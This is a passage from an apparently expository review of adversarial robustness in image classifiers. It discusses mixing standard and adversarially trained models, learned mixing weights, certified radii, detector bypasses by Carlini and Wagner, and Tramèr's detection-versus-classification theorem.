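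For an unaltered photograph of a cat, $h$ might wrongly favor "dog", with 0.55 against 0.30 for "cat", a margin of only 0.25. The standard classifier $g$ gives "cat" 0.98 and "dog" 0.01. The mixture gives "cat" $0.6\times0.30+0.4\times0.98=0.572$ and "dog" $0.6\times0.55+0.4\times0.01=0.334$, so this time $g$ corrects the error made by $h$.

If an attacked photograph of a dog produced the same four probabilities as in the second case, $h$ would be right and $g$ wrong, but the mixture would still answer "cat". With a fixed weight, only $h$'s margin can separate the two situations. Mixing therefore improves the trade-off to the extent that $h$ is more confident when it is right under attack than when it is wrong on clean images. The lemma does not imply this difference in confidence, so it has to be measured.

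### A certified radius from the Lipschitz constant

To use the lemma as a certificate, one needs a proof that $h$ keeps its margin throughout the ball. A Lipschitz constant provides one. A function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its value never changes by more than $L$ times the distance moved, $|f(x')-f(x)|\le L\|x'-x\|_p$. If the probabilities $H_y$ and $H_i$ have constants $L_y$ and $L_i$, a perturbation of size $\|\delta\|$ can reduce the lead of $y$ over $i$ by at most $(L_y+L_i)\|\delta\|$. The lead stays above $\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$, and the lemma applies, as long as

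$$\|\delta\|_p \;\le\; \min_{i\neq y}\; \frac{\alpha\big(H_y(x)-H_i(x)\big)+\alpha-1}{\alpha\,(L_y+L_i)}.$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by $\alpha$ shows that the radius is the amount by which the margin on the unperturbed image exceeds the required margin, divided by the rate at which an attacker can reduce that excess.

Suppose $h$ is a randomised smoothing classifier whose noise has standard deviation $s=0.5$, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Each class probability has a Lipschitz constant of $\sqrt{2/(\pi s^2)}\approx1.60$ in the Euclidean norm. If $h$ gives its most likely class a probability of 0.90 and the next 0.05, the certified radius of $h$ alone is $0.85/3.19\approx0.27$. Mixing at $\alpha=0.8$ reduces the radius to $(0.85-0.25)/3.19\approx0.19$, and mixing at $\alpha=0.6$ reduces it to about 0.06.

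For this kind of $h$, Bai and colleagues also prove a larger radius, which uses the inverse $\Phi^{-1}$ of the normal distribution function and the runner-up class $y'$:

$$\frac{s}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\Phi^{-1}(q)\big), \qquad p=\alpha H_y(x), \quad q=\alpha\,\big(1-H_{y'}(x)\big).$$

In the example this gives a radius of about 0.32 at $\alpha=0.8$, compared with 0.73 for $h$ alone. Either way, mixing reduces the radius considerably. Both radii are also far smaller than the usual attack on CIFAR-10 allows, since changing all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255 produces a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74.

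Bai and colleagues tested the certificates on CIFAR-10 by comparing a mixture with an ordinary smoothed classifier that used less noise, choosing $\alpha$ so that both had the same clean accuracy. With the Lipschitz radius, the mixture certified more images at large radii and fewer at small ones. With the tighter radius, the ordinary smoothed classifier could certify more images than the mixture. They attribute this to smoothed classifiers often being right with low confidence when the perturbation is large, which leaves no margin for mixing to use. The comparison with the tighter radius is more informative, and it gives no reason to prefer mixing when the goal is a certificate and the robust model is smoothed.

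The certificate also covers only $h$'s prediction, whether or not it is correct. When $g$ corrects one of $h$'s mistakes on a clean image, the corrected answer has no certificate, because the theory allows $g$'s prediction to change under any perturbation, however small. Certified accuracy therefore drops abruptly in the plots between a radius of zero and the smallest positive radius.

Adversarially trained networks, the usual choice for $h$, have no useful proven Lipschitz constant. Bai and colleagues estimate one by running PGD on the class probabilities near each image. For a TRADES network on CIFAR-10, they find that a class probability changes by about 0.125 on average within a budget of 8/255, and conclude that the theorem explains the mixture's measured robustness. The estimate doesn't fully support this conclusion, because PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so the true change can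 be larger. An average over ten classes can also hide a large change in two of them. The right class could lose more than 0.6 and one rival gain as much, and the average would still be 0.125. For such networks, the lemma is a good explanation of how the mixture can resist an attack, but it does not certify robustness.

### Attacking a pair of ResNet-18s

The main experiment with a fixed weight used two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one trained on clean images and the other on images perturbed with 20-step PGD. Bai and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and ran three 20-step PGD attacks at 8/255 on each mixture. The first used only the gradients of $g$, the second only those of $h$, and the third those of the whole mixture.

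As $\alpha$ rose and the mixture relied less on $g$, images altered to fool $g$ did less harm and images altered to fool $h$ did more. The second result shows that perturbations that fool $h$ are mostly harmless to $g$, so the two networks have different weaknesses.

Against the attack on the whole mixture, accuracy was close to zero for small $\alpha$. It jumped to more than 30% around $\alpha=0.5$, about two thirds of what $h$ achieves alone, and then rose more slowly. Clean accuracy fell gradually over the same range, from the 95.28% of $g$ towards the 83.53% of $h$. Most of the benefit of mixing comes from this difference, because setting $\alpha$ somewhat above one half gives a large part of the robustness of $h$ without most of its loss in clean accuracy.

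Bai and colleagues report that for $\alpha$ above 0.55, neither attack on a single network did more damage than the attack on the mixture. If the mixture's gradients were masked, attacks that don't use them should have done more damage, so this is some evidence that the robustness is real. The claim does not cover $\alpha$ close to 0.5, where the jump occurs, and all three attacks were PGD.

The confidence of the two networks explains the jump. The table gives each network's accuracy and its average margin on the images it classifies correctly and on those it classifies incorrectly.

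| Test images | $g$: accuracy | $g$: margin when right | $g$: margin when wrong | $h$: accuracy | $h$: margin when right | $h$: margin when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.28% | 0.982 | 0.698 | 83.53% | 0.854 | 0.434 |
| 20-step PGD | 0.10% | 0.602 | 0.998 | 44.17% | 0.768 | 0.635 |
| AutoAttack | 0.00% | – | 0.986 | 40.75% | 0.774 | 0.553 |

Under AutoAttack, $g$ is always wrong and nearly certain, with an average margin of 0.986, so the lemma's worst case is close to what happens in practice. The margin of $h$ averages 0.774 when it is right under AutoAttack, but only 0.434 when it is wrong on clean images.

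The medians are further apart, at 0.933 and 0.378. The required margin falls to 0.933 at $\alpha\approx0.52$. At larger $\alpha$, at least half of the attacked images that $h$ classifies correctly have a large enough margin to stay correct whatever $g$ outputs, which is why accuracy under attack rises so steeply just past one half. The required margin falls to 0.378 at $\alpha\approx0.73$. At smaller $\alpha$, more than half of $h$'s mistakes on clean images have a margin small enough for a confident $g$ to overturn, provided that $h$ gives the correct class a probability not too far below its highest. Between about 0.52 and 0.73, the mixture therefore keeps most of $h$'s correct answers under attack and can still correct many of its clean mistakes.

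These margins are favourable estimates, because a stronger search could find smaller ones. To measure them under AutoAttack, Bai and colleagues changed its code to return the perturbation with the smallest margin it had found. They ran only the two Auto-PGD attacks, because the other two had not fooled $h$ on any further images.

Bai and colleagues repeated the comparison with a newer standard network, ConvNeXt-T, paired with a TRADES model, and with a pair of ResNet-18s under an $\ell_2$ attack with a budget of 0.5. In all three settings, a mixture halved the clean error of $h$ and kept 80% of its accuracy under PGD. For the first ResNet-18 pair, this would raise clean accuracy from about 83.5% to 92% and lower accuracy under attack from about 44% to 35%. The loss in percentage points is about as large as the gain, so whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often a user expects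 to be attacked.

### Comparison with methods that retrain

A more demanding test is whether mixing two finished models does better than training one model for the balance one wants. Bai and colleagues compared it with three training methods on CIFAR-10:

- TRADES, with $\beta$ set to 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 6.
- Instance Adaptive Adversarial Training (IAAT), which gives each training image its own perturbation budget.
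- Properly Learned Smoothening (PLS), which averages weights over the course of training and softens the logits using the predictions of other trained models.

For a fair comparison, the mixture combined the TRADES model at $\beta=0$, which is a standard classifier, with the one at $\beta=6$. The mixture and TRADES therefore match at both endpoints and can differ only in how they move between them. Between the endpoints, the mixture was well above TRADES.

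The mixture performed about as well as IAAT and PLS. IAAT reached 89.19% clean accuracy and 53.73% accuracy under attack, and the mixture's curve passed through the same point. IAAT and PLS each offer one fixed balance between the two accuracies, while a user of the mixture can choose other points on the curve. For instance, at about 92.5% clean and 50% attacked accuracy, the mixture makes about 31% fewer clean errors than IAAT but is just under four points less robust.

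All these figures use 20-step PGD, which Bai and colleagues describe as a weaker attack that defences can circumvent. In the table above, replacing PGD with AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of the robust ResNet-18 from 44.17% to 40.75%. That drop of 3.4 points is nearly as large as the difference between IAAT and the more accurate mixture. If a mixture loses more accuracy under AutoAttack than a single network does, it would compare less well with IAAT than the plot shows. The mixture's large advantage over TRADES in the middle of the range is less likely to disappear under a stronger attack, though only two trained models define the TRADES curve there. The mixture also runs two networks of the same size for each image, while its competitors each run one.

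Despite these doubts, the mixture keeps some of its practical appeal. Replacing its standard classifier with a ConvNeXt-T network improved the whole curve without any training. An IAAT user would have to repeat the adversarial training to benefit from a better architecture.

### Calibrated ensembles for natural shift

Averaging the probabilities of a standard and a robust model had already worked for natural distribution shift. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) studied cases such as satellite images of countries missing from the training set. Their robust models are trained to ignore clues that are useful only in the training data and, like adversarially trained models, are less accurate than standard models on ordinary test images.

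Kumar and colleagues first calibrate each model, so that its confidence matches its accuracy. They divide the logits $f(x)$ by a number $T$, called the temperature, and choose $T$ so that on $n$ held-out images of the ordinary kind

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_i\,\sigma\big(f(x_j)/T\big)_i \;\approx\; \text{the accuracy of } f.$$

The ensemble then adds the two models' probabilities with equal weight. Across 11 natural shifts, it averaged 90.3% accuracy on ordinary test data and 74.5% on shifted data. The standard models averaged 88.7% and 65.2%, and the robust models 86.8% and 72.3%. The ensemble therefore beat both of its members on both kinds of data, unlike the mixtures for adversarial robustness.

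The analysis by Kumar and colleagues helps to explain the difference. In many natural shifts, a clue that the standard model relies on is missing. In one of their examples, the training images for the bear class show black bears and sloth bears, while the shifted images show brown bears and polar bears. If the standard model relies on the sloth bear's shaggy mane, that clue is absent from the shifted images, and in the idealised case the model gives every class the same probability. The robust model then determines the ensemble's prediction. But if the clue is present and points to the wrong class, the standard model gives that class a high probability, and the ensemble's accuracy falls between those of its two members. Kumar and colleagues confirmed this on three datasets that researchers had built to contain misleading clues.

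An adversarial attack on $g$ is an extreme case of a misleading clue. With equal weights, $\alpha=0.5$, the lemma requires a margin of 1 and so protects practically nothing. Calibrating on ordinary images would not solve the problem, since Kumar and colleagues note that models calibrated this way are usually badly calibrated on shifted data. The mixed classifier therefore has to give $h$ more than half the weight, which sacrifices some of the accuracy that equal weights would bring on clean images.

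Kumar and colleagues prove that adding logits is the best way to combine two calibrated models if the classes are equally common and the models' outputs are independent given the true class. In their experiments, however, adding probabilities was slightly more reliable on shifted data. They also show that adding logits can fail when the models are not calibrated. For example, if one model's logits are multiplied by a large number, that model determines every prediction. Under attack, $g$ is about as badly calibrated as a model can be, so the theorem does not apply.

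### Training the two halves together

Bai and colleagues leave both classifiers as they are. In *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) start from the same weighted average but continue training both classifiers. Each classifier is a mixture of experts, a model in which a small router sends each image to one of several networks, here four. They adapt the Lipschitz certificate to this architecture by adding terms for how fast the router's weights can change. From the certificate, they argue that the best way to improve the combination is to enlarge the robust classifier's margin, because a larger $\alpha$ would lower clean accuracy and their robust training has already reduced the Lipschitz constants.

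Their joint training alternates between two steps. The first updates the robust half on images perturbed with PGD. It adds a penalty when a perturbation changes the output of the expert that the router ranks second, so that the model doesn't collapse if an attack makes the router switch experts. The second step updates both halves to reduce the mixture's ordinary loss on clean images. After training with $\alpha=0.7$ on CIFAR-10, margins were larger in all ten classes, by 1.25% to 14.42%.

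The table below compares the mixture of two finished models with the jointly trained one, both at $\alpha=0.7$. The budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The last column gives the mixture's accuracy on images that AutoAttack altered using only the mixture's standard classifier.

| Mixture | Clean | PGD on the whole | AutoAttack on the whole | AutoAttack on the standard half |
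|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, finished models | 89.81% | 67.81% | 33.64% | 14.34% |
| CIFAR-10, joint training | 92.29% | 74.62% | 54.55% | 45.55% |
| TinyImageNet, finished models | 80.74% | 53.11% | 51.27% | 26.88% |
| TinyImageNet, joint training | 84.91% | 57.39% | 52.91% | 28.82% |

On CIFAR-10, the untrained mixture is only half as robust under AutoAttack as under PGD, a much larger drop than the robust ResNet-18 suffered. Attacking the standard classifier alone does more damage than attacking the whole mixture, which is more troubling. An attacker who knows the whole mixture can always choose to attack only one classifier, so a sound attack on the whole should do at least as much damage. The attacks on the whole mixture must therefore be missing many adversarial examples, and the figures in the last column are better upper limits on robust accuracy than those Zhang and colleagues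 emphasise.

The likely cause is the router, whose hard switch between experts masks gradients. Zhang and colleagues' standard mixture of experts, which had no robust training, keeps 52.54% accuracy when PGD attacks the whole model and 3.11% when it attacks only the experts. Bai and colleagues' standard ResNet-18 keeps 0.10% under a PGD attack with fewer steps. Zhang and colleagues know of the problem and also ran an attack that replaces the switch with a smooth average over all experts, but they report its results only for single models, not for the mixtures of two.

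In the last column, joint training still raises accuracy from 14.34% to 45.55% on CIFAR-10 and by about two points on TinyImageNet. Clean accuracy improves on both datasets, and the jointly trained mixtures even surpass their own standard classifiers from before joint training (92.14% and 82.05%). Some of that gain may come from training for longer on clean images.

Joint training also removes the main convenience of mixing, because replacing either classifier with a better model means training the pair again. Two other proposals keep both classifiers frozen and try to improve on a single fixed weight. One trains a separate network to choose $\alpha$ for each image. The other, MixedNUTS, reshapes $h$'s confidence before averaging.

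## A trained network that sets the weight for each input

A fixed mixing weight gives the standard classifier $g$ the same influence on every image, although $g$ is usually right on clean images and nearly always wrong on attacked ones. Bai and colleagues therefore added a mixing network, a small neural network that sets the weight $\alpha$ separately for each image. They call this method adaptive smoothing. On CIFAR-100, it raised clean accuracy by ten points and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by about four. It also lets attackers target the mixing network as well as the two classifiers.

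### Why the best weight varies

The best weight $\alpha$ depends on whether someone has attacked the image and which model they targeted. On a clean image, $g$ is more accurate, so a low $\alpha$ is best. If an attacker has altered the image to fool $g$, the mixture should rely on the robust classifier $h$. If the attacker targeted only $h$, $g$ is again the better choice, because perturbations that fool $h$ are mostly harmless to $g$.

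An attacker who knows about the mixture will target both models at once. Bai and colleagues tested this case by building fixed-weight mixtures from two CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s, attacking each mixture with 20-step PGD, and measuring the accuracy of the standard classifier $g$ and the robust classifier $h$ separately on the resulting images. $h$ was more accurate for every mixture with $\alpha$ up to 0.9967, even when $g$ had only 0.5% of the weight, and $g$ was more accurate only above that value. It is therefore nearly always better to rely on $h$ when a competent attack targets the whole mixture.

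Bai and colleagues prove that an ideal weighting function exists, but their proof uses the true label to choose the weight, so in practice they have to approximate the function with a trained network.

### How the mixing network works

The design comes from an attack detector that Metzen and colleagues published in 2017. Their detector is a small network attached to an image classifier. Its input is the classifier's features, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, and its output is the probability that the image is adversarial. Bai and colleagues adapted it to a pair of ResNets as follows:

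1. The image passes through $g$ and $h$ as usual. Both classifiers are frozen, meaning that training the mixing network does not change their weights.
2. The mixing network takes the features from the first convolutional layer of each classifier and joins them into one input.
3. A body based on ResNet-18 processes this input. Partway through, it also receives features from the second block of each classifier, after a small linear layer has reduced their number.
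4. The last layers turn the result into a single number $t$, and the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps it to a value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

The mixture's output $h^{\alpha_\theta}(x)$ is the same weighted average as before, except that a mixing network with parameters $\theta$ now sets the weight $\alpha_\theta(x)$ for each image.

Metzen and colleagues used features from one classifier at one depth. Bai and colleagues used features from two depths because an attacker can sometimes make an image's features at a single layer resemble those of a different image. They also kept the network deterministic, since defences that use randomness are hard to test properly. The whole system is differentiable, so an attacker can compute gradients through the mixing network and both classifiers.

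Replacing a classifier is harder with a mixing network than with a fixed weight. The network depends on the internal features of both classifiers, so replacing either one requires training a new mixing network, though neither classifier needs retraining.

### The training loss

The obvious training objective for the mixing network, the mixture's cross-entropy loss on clean and attacked images, does not teach it to choose $g$ when an attacker targets $h$, even though $g is usually the better choice on test images. This is because $h$ resists attacks far better on its own training images than on test images. The two classifiers therefore tend to have similar losses on attacked training images, and choosing $g$ does not reduce the mixture's loss.

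A second loss avoids this by giving the mixing network a direct target. For each training image, Bai and colleagues set a label $\tilde\alpha$ to 0 if $g$ should decide and to 1 if $h$ should, depending on whether and how they had attacked the image. The binary cross-entropy loss $\ell_{\text{BCE}}$ measures how far $\alpha_\theta$ is from that label. Used alone, this loss penalizes a given error in $\alpha_\theta$ equally on every image, even though on some images both classifiers are right and the weight hardly matters, while on others a small error changes the prediction.

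They therefore combined the two losses and added their product:

$$c_{\text{CE}}\,\ell_{\text{CE}}\big(h^{\alpha_\theta}(x+\delta),y\big) + c_{\text{BCE}}\,\ell_{\text{BCE}}\big(\alpha_\theta(x+\delta),\tilde\alpha\big) + c_{\text{prod}}\,\ell_{\text{CE}}\big(h^{\alpha_\theta}(x+\delta),y\big)\,\ell_{\text{BCE}}\big(\alpha_\theta(x+\delta),\tilde\alpha\big).$$

The product is small when the mixture classifies the image correctly and confidently, and large when both the mixture and the weight are wrong, so training concentrates on the images for which the weight matters.

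To test the loss, Bai and colleagues trained mixing networks on CIFAR-10 with twelve combinations of the three constants. They then added a constant to each network's output before the sigmoid, so that every mixture had a clean accuracy of 90%, and compared accuracy under PGD, which ranged from 52.8% to 55.1%. The best combination used the binary loss and a small product term, without a separate cross-entropy term. The binary loss alone gave 54.5% and the cross-entropy loss alone 54.4%. Chance in training could explain many of these small differences, so the experiment is weak evidence that each part is needed. All twelve networks also had a normalisation layer at the output to stop them from always favouring $h$, which may have hidden the main weakness of the cross-entropy loss.

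The same experiment most directly measures what the mixing network adds. At 90% clean accuracy, a mixture with a constant $\alpha$ scored 52.6% under PGD, while the best mixing network scored 55.7% after some rescaling of its output. This 3.1-point gain is only a rough guide to the benefit, because PGD is a weaker attack than AutoAttack and because another mixing network for the same kind of pair, described below, did better on both clean and attacked images.

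### Training on attacks against the mixing network

Attackers can try to push $\alpha$ down so that the mixture relies on $g$, which is easy to fool. Bai and colleagues tested this with four attacks, all with a budget of 8/255:

- Grey-box PGD takes 20 steps using the gradients of $g$ and $h$, but not those of the mixing network.
- White-box PGD also follows the gradients through the mixing network.
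- AutoAttack has the same full access and runs its usual four attacks.
- Adaptive AutoAttack adds an Auto-PGD component that explicitly tries to lower $\alpha$.

They trained three versions of the mixing network, each on clean images and images from one of the first three attacks. For the AutoAttack version, they used only the two Auto-PGD attacks, leaving out FAB and Square Attack to save time. They varied the budget and number of steps at random when generating training images, so that the network would not adapt to one attack strength. They also gave the attacker's objective a randomly weighted term that rewards lowering $\alpha$, so the mixing network trains on images that target it as well as the two classifiers.

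The table shows results for smaller CIFAR-10 models and for a CIFAR-100 pair. The CIFAR-10 mixture combines a ResNet-18 with a TRADES model, and the CIFAR-100 mixture combines the ResNet-152 from earlier with an older robust WideResNet-70-16. For $h$ alone, the two PGD attacks are identical.

| Model | Clean | Grey-box PGD | White-box PGD | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
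| CIFAR-10, $h$ alone | 84.92% | 57.16% | 57.16% | 53.09% | – |
| Mixture trained on grey-box PGD | 92.05% | 57.22% | 56.63% | 40.04% | 39.85% |
| Mixture trained on white-box PGD | 92.07% | 57.25% | 57.09% | 40.02% | 39.70% |
| Mixture trained on AutoAttack | 91.51% | 56.30% | 56.29% | 42.78% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, $h$ alone | 69.17% | 40.86% | 40.86% | 36.98% | – |
| Mixture trained on grey-box PGD | 83.99% | 40.04% | 30.59% | 23.54% | 23.78% |
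| Mixture trained on white-box PGD | 83.96% | 39.80% | 34.48% | 26.37% | 26.17% |
| Mixture trained on AutoAttack | 80.90% | 39.26% | 38.92% | 32.94% | 32.80% |

Under grey-box PGD, which does not target the mixing network, the mixtures gain clean accuracy and lose little robustness. The first CIFAR-100 mixture is almost 15 points more accurate than $h$ on clean images and less than one point less robust. But its accuracy under attack falls from 40.04% to 30.59% when the attacker can follow the mixing network's gradients, and to 23.78% under adaptive AutoAttack, so most of its apparent advantage depends on the grey-box attack.

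Training on stronger attacks recovers part of the loss. The CIFAR-100 mixture trained on AutoAttack has 32.80% accuracy under the adaptive attack, 4.2 points less than $h$ has under AutoAttack, and is 11.7 points more accurate than $h$ on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the best version gains only 6.6 points of clean accuracy and loses 10.4 points of robust accuracy. It makes 44% fewer errors than $h$ on clean images and keeps 80% of $h$'s robust accuracy. Fixed-weight mixtures of other CIFAR-10 models halved the clean errors and also kept 80% of the robust accuracy, but under the weaker PGD attack.

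Even the version trained on AutoAttack loses more accuracy than $h$ does when the attack gets stronger. On CIFAR-10, replacing PGD with AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of $h$ by 4.1 points and that of the mixture by 13.5. A mixture's accuracy under PGD is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy under a stronger attack, and an attack stronger than AutoAttack might widen the difference again.

The adaptive component of the last attack had little effect, lowering accuracy by at most 0.32 points. One mixture scored 0.24 points higher under the full attack than under ordinary AutoAttack, which should not happen if the full attack includes all of AutoAttack. AutoAttack already has access to the mixing network's gradients, so the extra component may have had little to add. The component may also have been a weak attack.

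### Results with stronger classifiers

To compare their method with the best published defences, Bai and colleagues used stronger pairs. In each pair, $g$ is a fine-tuned ResNet-152, and the CIFAR-10 version has a clean accuracy of 98.50%. Wang and colleagues trained the first two robust classifiers with synthetic images, and the third is the older CIFAR-100 model from the previous table.

| Pair | Clean, $h$ alone | AutoAttack, $h$ alone | Clean, mixture | AutoAttack, mixture | Range of $\alpha$ at test time |
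|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 95.23% | 68.06% | 0.96 to 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% | 42.67% | 85.21% | 38.72% | 0.84 to 0.99 |
| CIFAR-100, older $h$ | 69.17% | 36.98% | 80.18% | 35.15% | 0.815 to 0.915 |

On CIFAR-10, the mixture gains 2.0 points of clean accuracy and loses 2.6 points of robust accuracy. Bai and colleagues point out that $h$ was already so accurate on this dataset that it left little room for improvement. The results are much better on CIFAR-100, where the mixture with the newer $h$ makes about 1,000 fewer mistakes on the 10,000 clean test images and about 400 more under AutoAttack. When they submitted the paper, only the mixture's own robust classifier had a higher robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-100, and no other listed model came within ten points of the mixture's clean accuracy.

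These mixtures did not trigger AutoAttack's warning about unreliable results. This is evidence against simple gradient masking, but better gradient attacks may still exist.

The last column of the table shows that the mixing network can vary the weights in these models much less than its design suggests. Bai and colleagues let $\alpha$ range from 0 to 1 during training, so that the simulated attacker could exploit the network as much as possible and produce varied training images. At test time, they restricted $\alpha$ to a narrow band, so $g$ never gets more than 4% of the weight on CIFAR-10.

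The restriction on $\alpha$ limits what an attacker can gain by fooling the mixing network. Under the margin lemma, the margin $h$ needs is largest at the lowest $\alpha$ allowed. That margin is 0.042 for the CIFAR-10 mixture, and 0.190 and 0.227 for the CIFAR-100 mixtures. If $h$ keeps at least that margin throughout the attack budget, the prediction is safe even if the attacker controls the mixing network completely.

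$g$ can correct some of $h$'s mistakes with such a small share probably partly because Bai and colleagues also rescaled the classifiers' outputs, making $h$ less confident and $g$ more confident. This lowers $h$'s lead on its mistakes, so a small share for $g$ is enough to overturn them. It also lowers $h$'s lead on attacked images, so a weight of 0.96 gives less protection here than it would with the original outputs.

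Both CIFAR-100 experiments with the older robust model used the same two classifiers, so their results can be compared. The mixture in the earlier table, trained on AutoAttack, reached 80.90% clean accuracy and 32.94% under AutoAttack. The one in the later table reached 80.18% and 35.15%, which is 0.7 points lower on clean data and 2.2 points higher under attack. The later recipe included the narrow band for $\alpha$, the rescaled outputs and a more stable training procedure, so one can't attribute the improvement to any one of them. The comparison suggests that careful tuning around the mixing network matters about as much as the network itself.

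### The mixing network as an attack detector

The main objection to adaptive smoothing is that the mixing network has to detect attacks, and researchers have broken many attack detectors. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten detection methods from seven papers and defeated all of them, including the one by Metzen and colleagues that the mixing network adapts.

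They rebuilt that detector on a CIFAR-10 ResNet and confirmed that it caught 99% of images made with two simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, whose author took no account of the detector, the best version they could train caught 81% while wrongly flagging 28% of clean images. They then attacked the classifier and the detector together. Let $Z_F(x)_i$ be the classifier's logit for class $i$ of $N$, and let $Z_D(x)$ be the detector's logit, which is positive when it flags the image. Carlini and Wagner combined them into a single classifier with one extra class for flagged images:

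$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & \text{for } i \le N,\\ (Z_D(x)+1)\,\max_j Z_F(x)_j & \text{for } i = N+1.\end{cases}$$

(This $G$ is unrelated to the standard classifier's probabilities.) When the detector flags the image, $Z_D$ is positive and the extra class has the highest score, provided that the highest ordinary logit is positive. When the detector doesn't flag it, $G$ predicts the same class as the ordinary classifier. An attacker who makes $G$ predict a chosen ordinary class therefore fools both networks, and can do so with standard attack software.

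The attack defeated the detector completely. It needed an average perturbation 34% larger than without a detector (0.227 instead of 0.169 in Euclidean length), but the altered images still looked identical to the originals. Hiding the detector from the attacker helped little. In a test on handwritten digits, attackers who knew the classifier trained a substitute detector on different data, and 84% of the images that fooled the substitute also fooled the real detector, rising to 98% with larger perturbations.

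This result does not show that the mixing network fails in the same way, because Bai and colleagues trained that network on attacks that targeted it, whereas Carlini and Wagner did not train the detector on such attacks. The consequences of failure also differ, since an attacker who gets past the detector has also fooled the only classifier behind it. An attacker who fools the mixing network can lower $\alpha$ only to the bottom of its band, where $h$ still has most of the weight.

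The warning about weak tests still applies. The detector caught 99% of the attacks that were easiest to detect and none of those designed to evade it. The CIFAR-100 mixture trained on grey-box PGD had a similar but smaller drop, with accuracy falling from 40.04% to 23.78%.

### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

A more general objection comes from a theorem. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, considers a detector that may either name a class or refuse to answer, written $\bot$. Such a detector $f$ is robust on an image $x$ with label $y$ if it classifies $x$ correctly and, for every altered image $\hat x$ within the budget $\epsilon$, either gives the right class or refuses. Its robust error is the share of images for which this fails:

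$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat x)\le\epsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f(x)\neq y \ \text{ or }\ f(\hat x)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\Big].$$

Refusing every image would not help, because refusing a clean image counts as an error. By the theorem, anyone with a detector of robust error $\beta$ at budget $\epsilon$ can build a classifier that always answers and has robust error of at most $\beta$ at budget $\epsilon/2$. The new classifier is also at least as accurate as the detector on clean images.

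Given an image $\hat x$, the classifier runs the detector and returns its answer unless the detector rejects the image. In that case, the classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the class of that image.

To see why this works, suppose the attacker moved a clean image $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to get $\hat x$, and the detector is robust on $x$. The search cannot come up empty, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. Any image $x'$ that the search finds satisfies

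$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon,$$

so it lies within the detector's budget around $x$. Since the detector accepted $x'$ and is robust on $x$, it must have given the right class. The factor of two comes from these two steps of $\epsilon/2$, one by the attacker and one by the search. Error-correcting codes have the same property: a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

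Tramèr also proves the converse, that one can turn a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ into a detector for $\epsilon$. The detector rejects an image if the classifier assigns a different class to any image within $\epsilon/2$ of it. If an attacker could get a wrong answer accepted at distance $\epsilon$ from $x$, the point halfway between would also have the wrong class, which contradicts the classifier's robustness at $\epsilon/2$. But the detector's clean accuracy may be only as high as the original classifier's robust accuracy, so the converse is of little use for recovering clean accuracy.

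The search in the first construction is far too slow for a neural network, so the theorem does not provide a practical classifier. Tramèr uses the theorem to judge whether claims about detectors are plausible. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the claimed results would imply classifiers far more robust than any known. One paper claimed 75% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 detector against perturbations of Euclidean length up to 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that length, 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. He thinks the main cause is that most of these papers tested only fixed attacks. But a detector tested with an adaptive attack had the same problem. Its claimed robust accuracy was at least 56%, while the best classifier reached 10% at half the perturbation size.

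Results for certified methods, which cannot overstate robustness, closely fit the factor of two. In Tramèr's comparison on CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255, and the best certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

### What the theorem means for a mixture

The theorem makes a perfect mixing network very unlikely. Suppose one could tell clean CIFAR-10 images from attacked ones at 8/255 without error. A system could then return $g$'s answer for images judged clean and refuse the rest, making it a detector with 98.5% robust accuracy. By the theorem, it could be turned into a classifier with at least 98.5% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had about 79% at that budget, without extra training data. The theorem only rules out a perfect mixing network if slow classifiers face the same limits as fast ones. Tramèr thinks they probably do,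 because the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited by data rather than computing power, but he says the question is open.

The published results for adaptive smoothing include no such claim. The mixture always outputs a class and is less robust than $h$ alone, so applying the theorem to it gives only a classifier with the same robust accuracy at half the budget, which the mixture already is. The theorem therefore gives no reason to doubt the 68.06% on CIFAR-10 or the 38.72% on CIFAR-100. It does give reason to doubt the hope in Bai and colleagues' conclusion that progress in detecting attacks will improve the method much further. Some improvement is still possible, because a detector at 8/255 only has to match a classifier at 4/255, and classifiers do considerably better at the smaller budget.

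Bai and colleagues respond to the bypass by Carlini and Wagner by arguing that a detector works against the kinds of attack in its training data, so training on varied and strong attacks, including attacks on the detector itself, should make it work against more kinds. They acknowledge that no one can cover every possible attack and that it is unclear how much variety is enough. Their results only partly support the argument, because the mixing network that did best under AutoAttack had trained on two of AutoAttack's four components, and the attack meant to lower $\alpha$ resembled one used in its training. The test attacks were therefore close to the training attacks, and the mixtures trained on PGD show how much accuracy can fall when the two differ.

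Their other reply is that the method does not depend heavily on the mixing network, since even a constant $\alpha$ improves the trade-off. This defence is more convincing, and the narrow bands for $\alpha$ strengthen it. It also means that the mixing network accounts for less of the benchmark results. In the one direct comparison at equal clean accuracy, the mixing network added about three points under PGD, but it was another network to train, run and defend.

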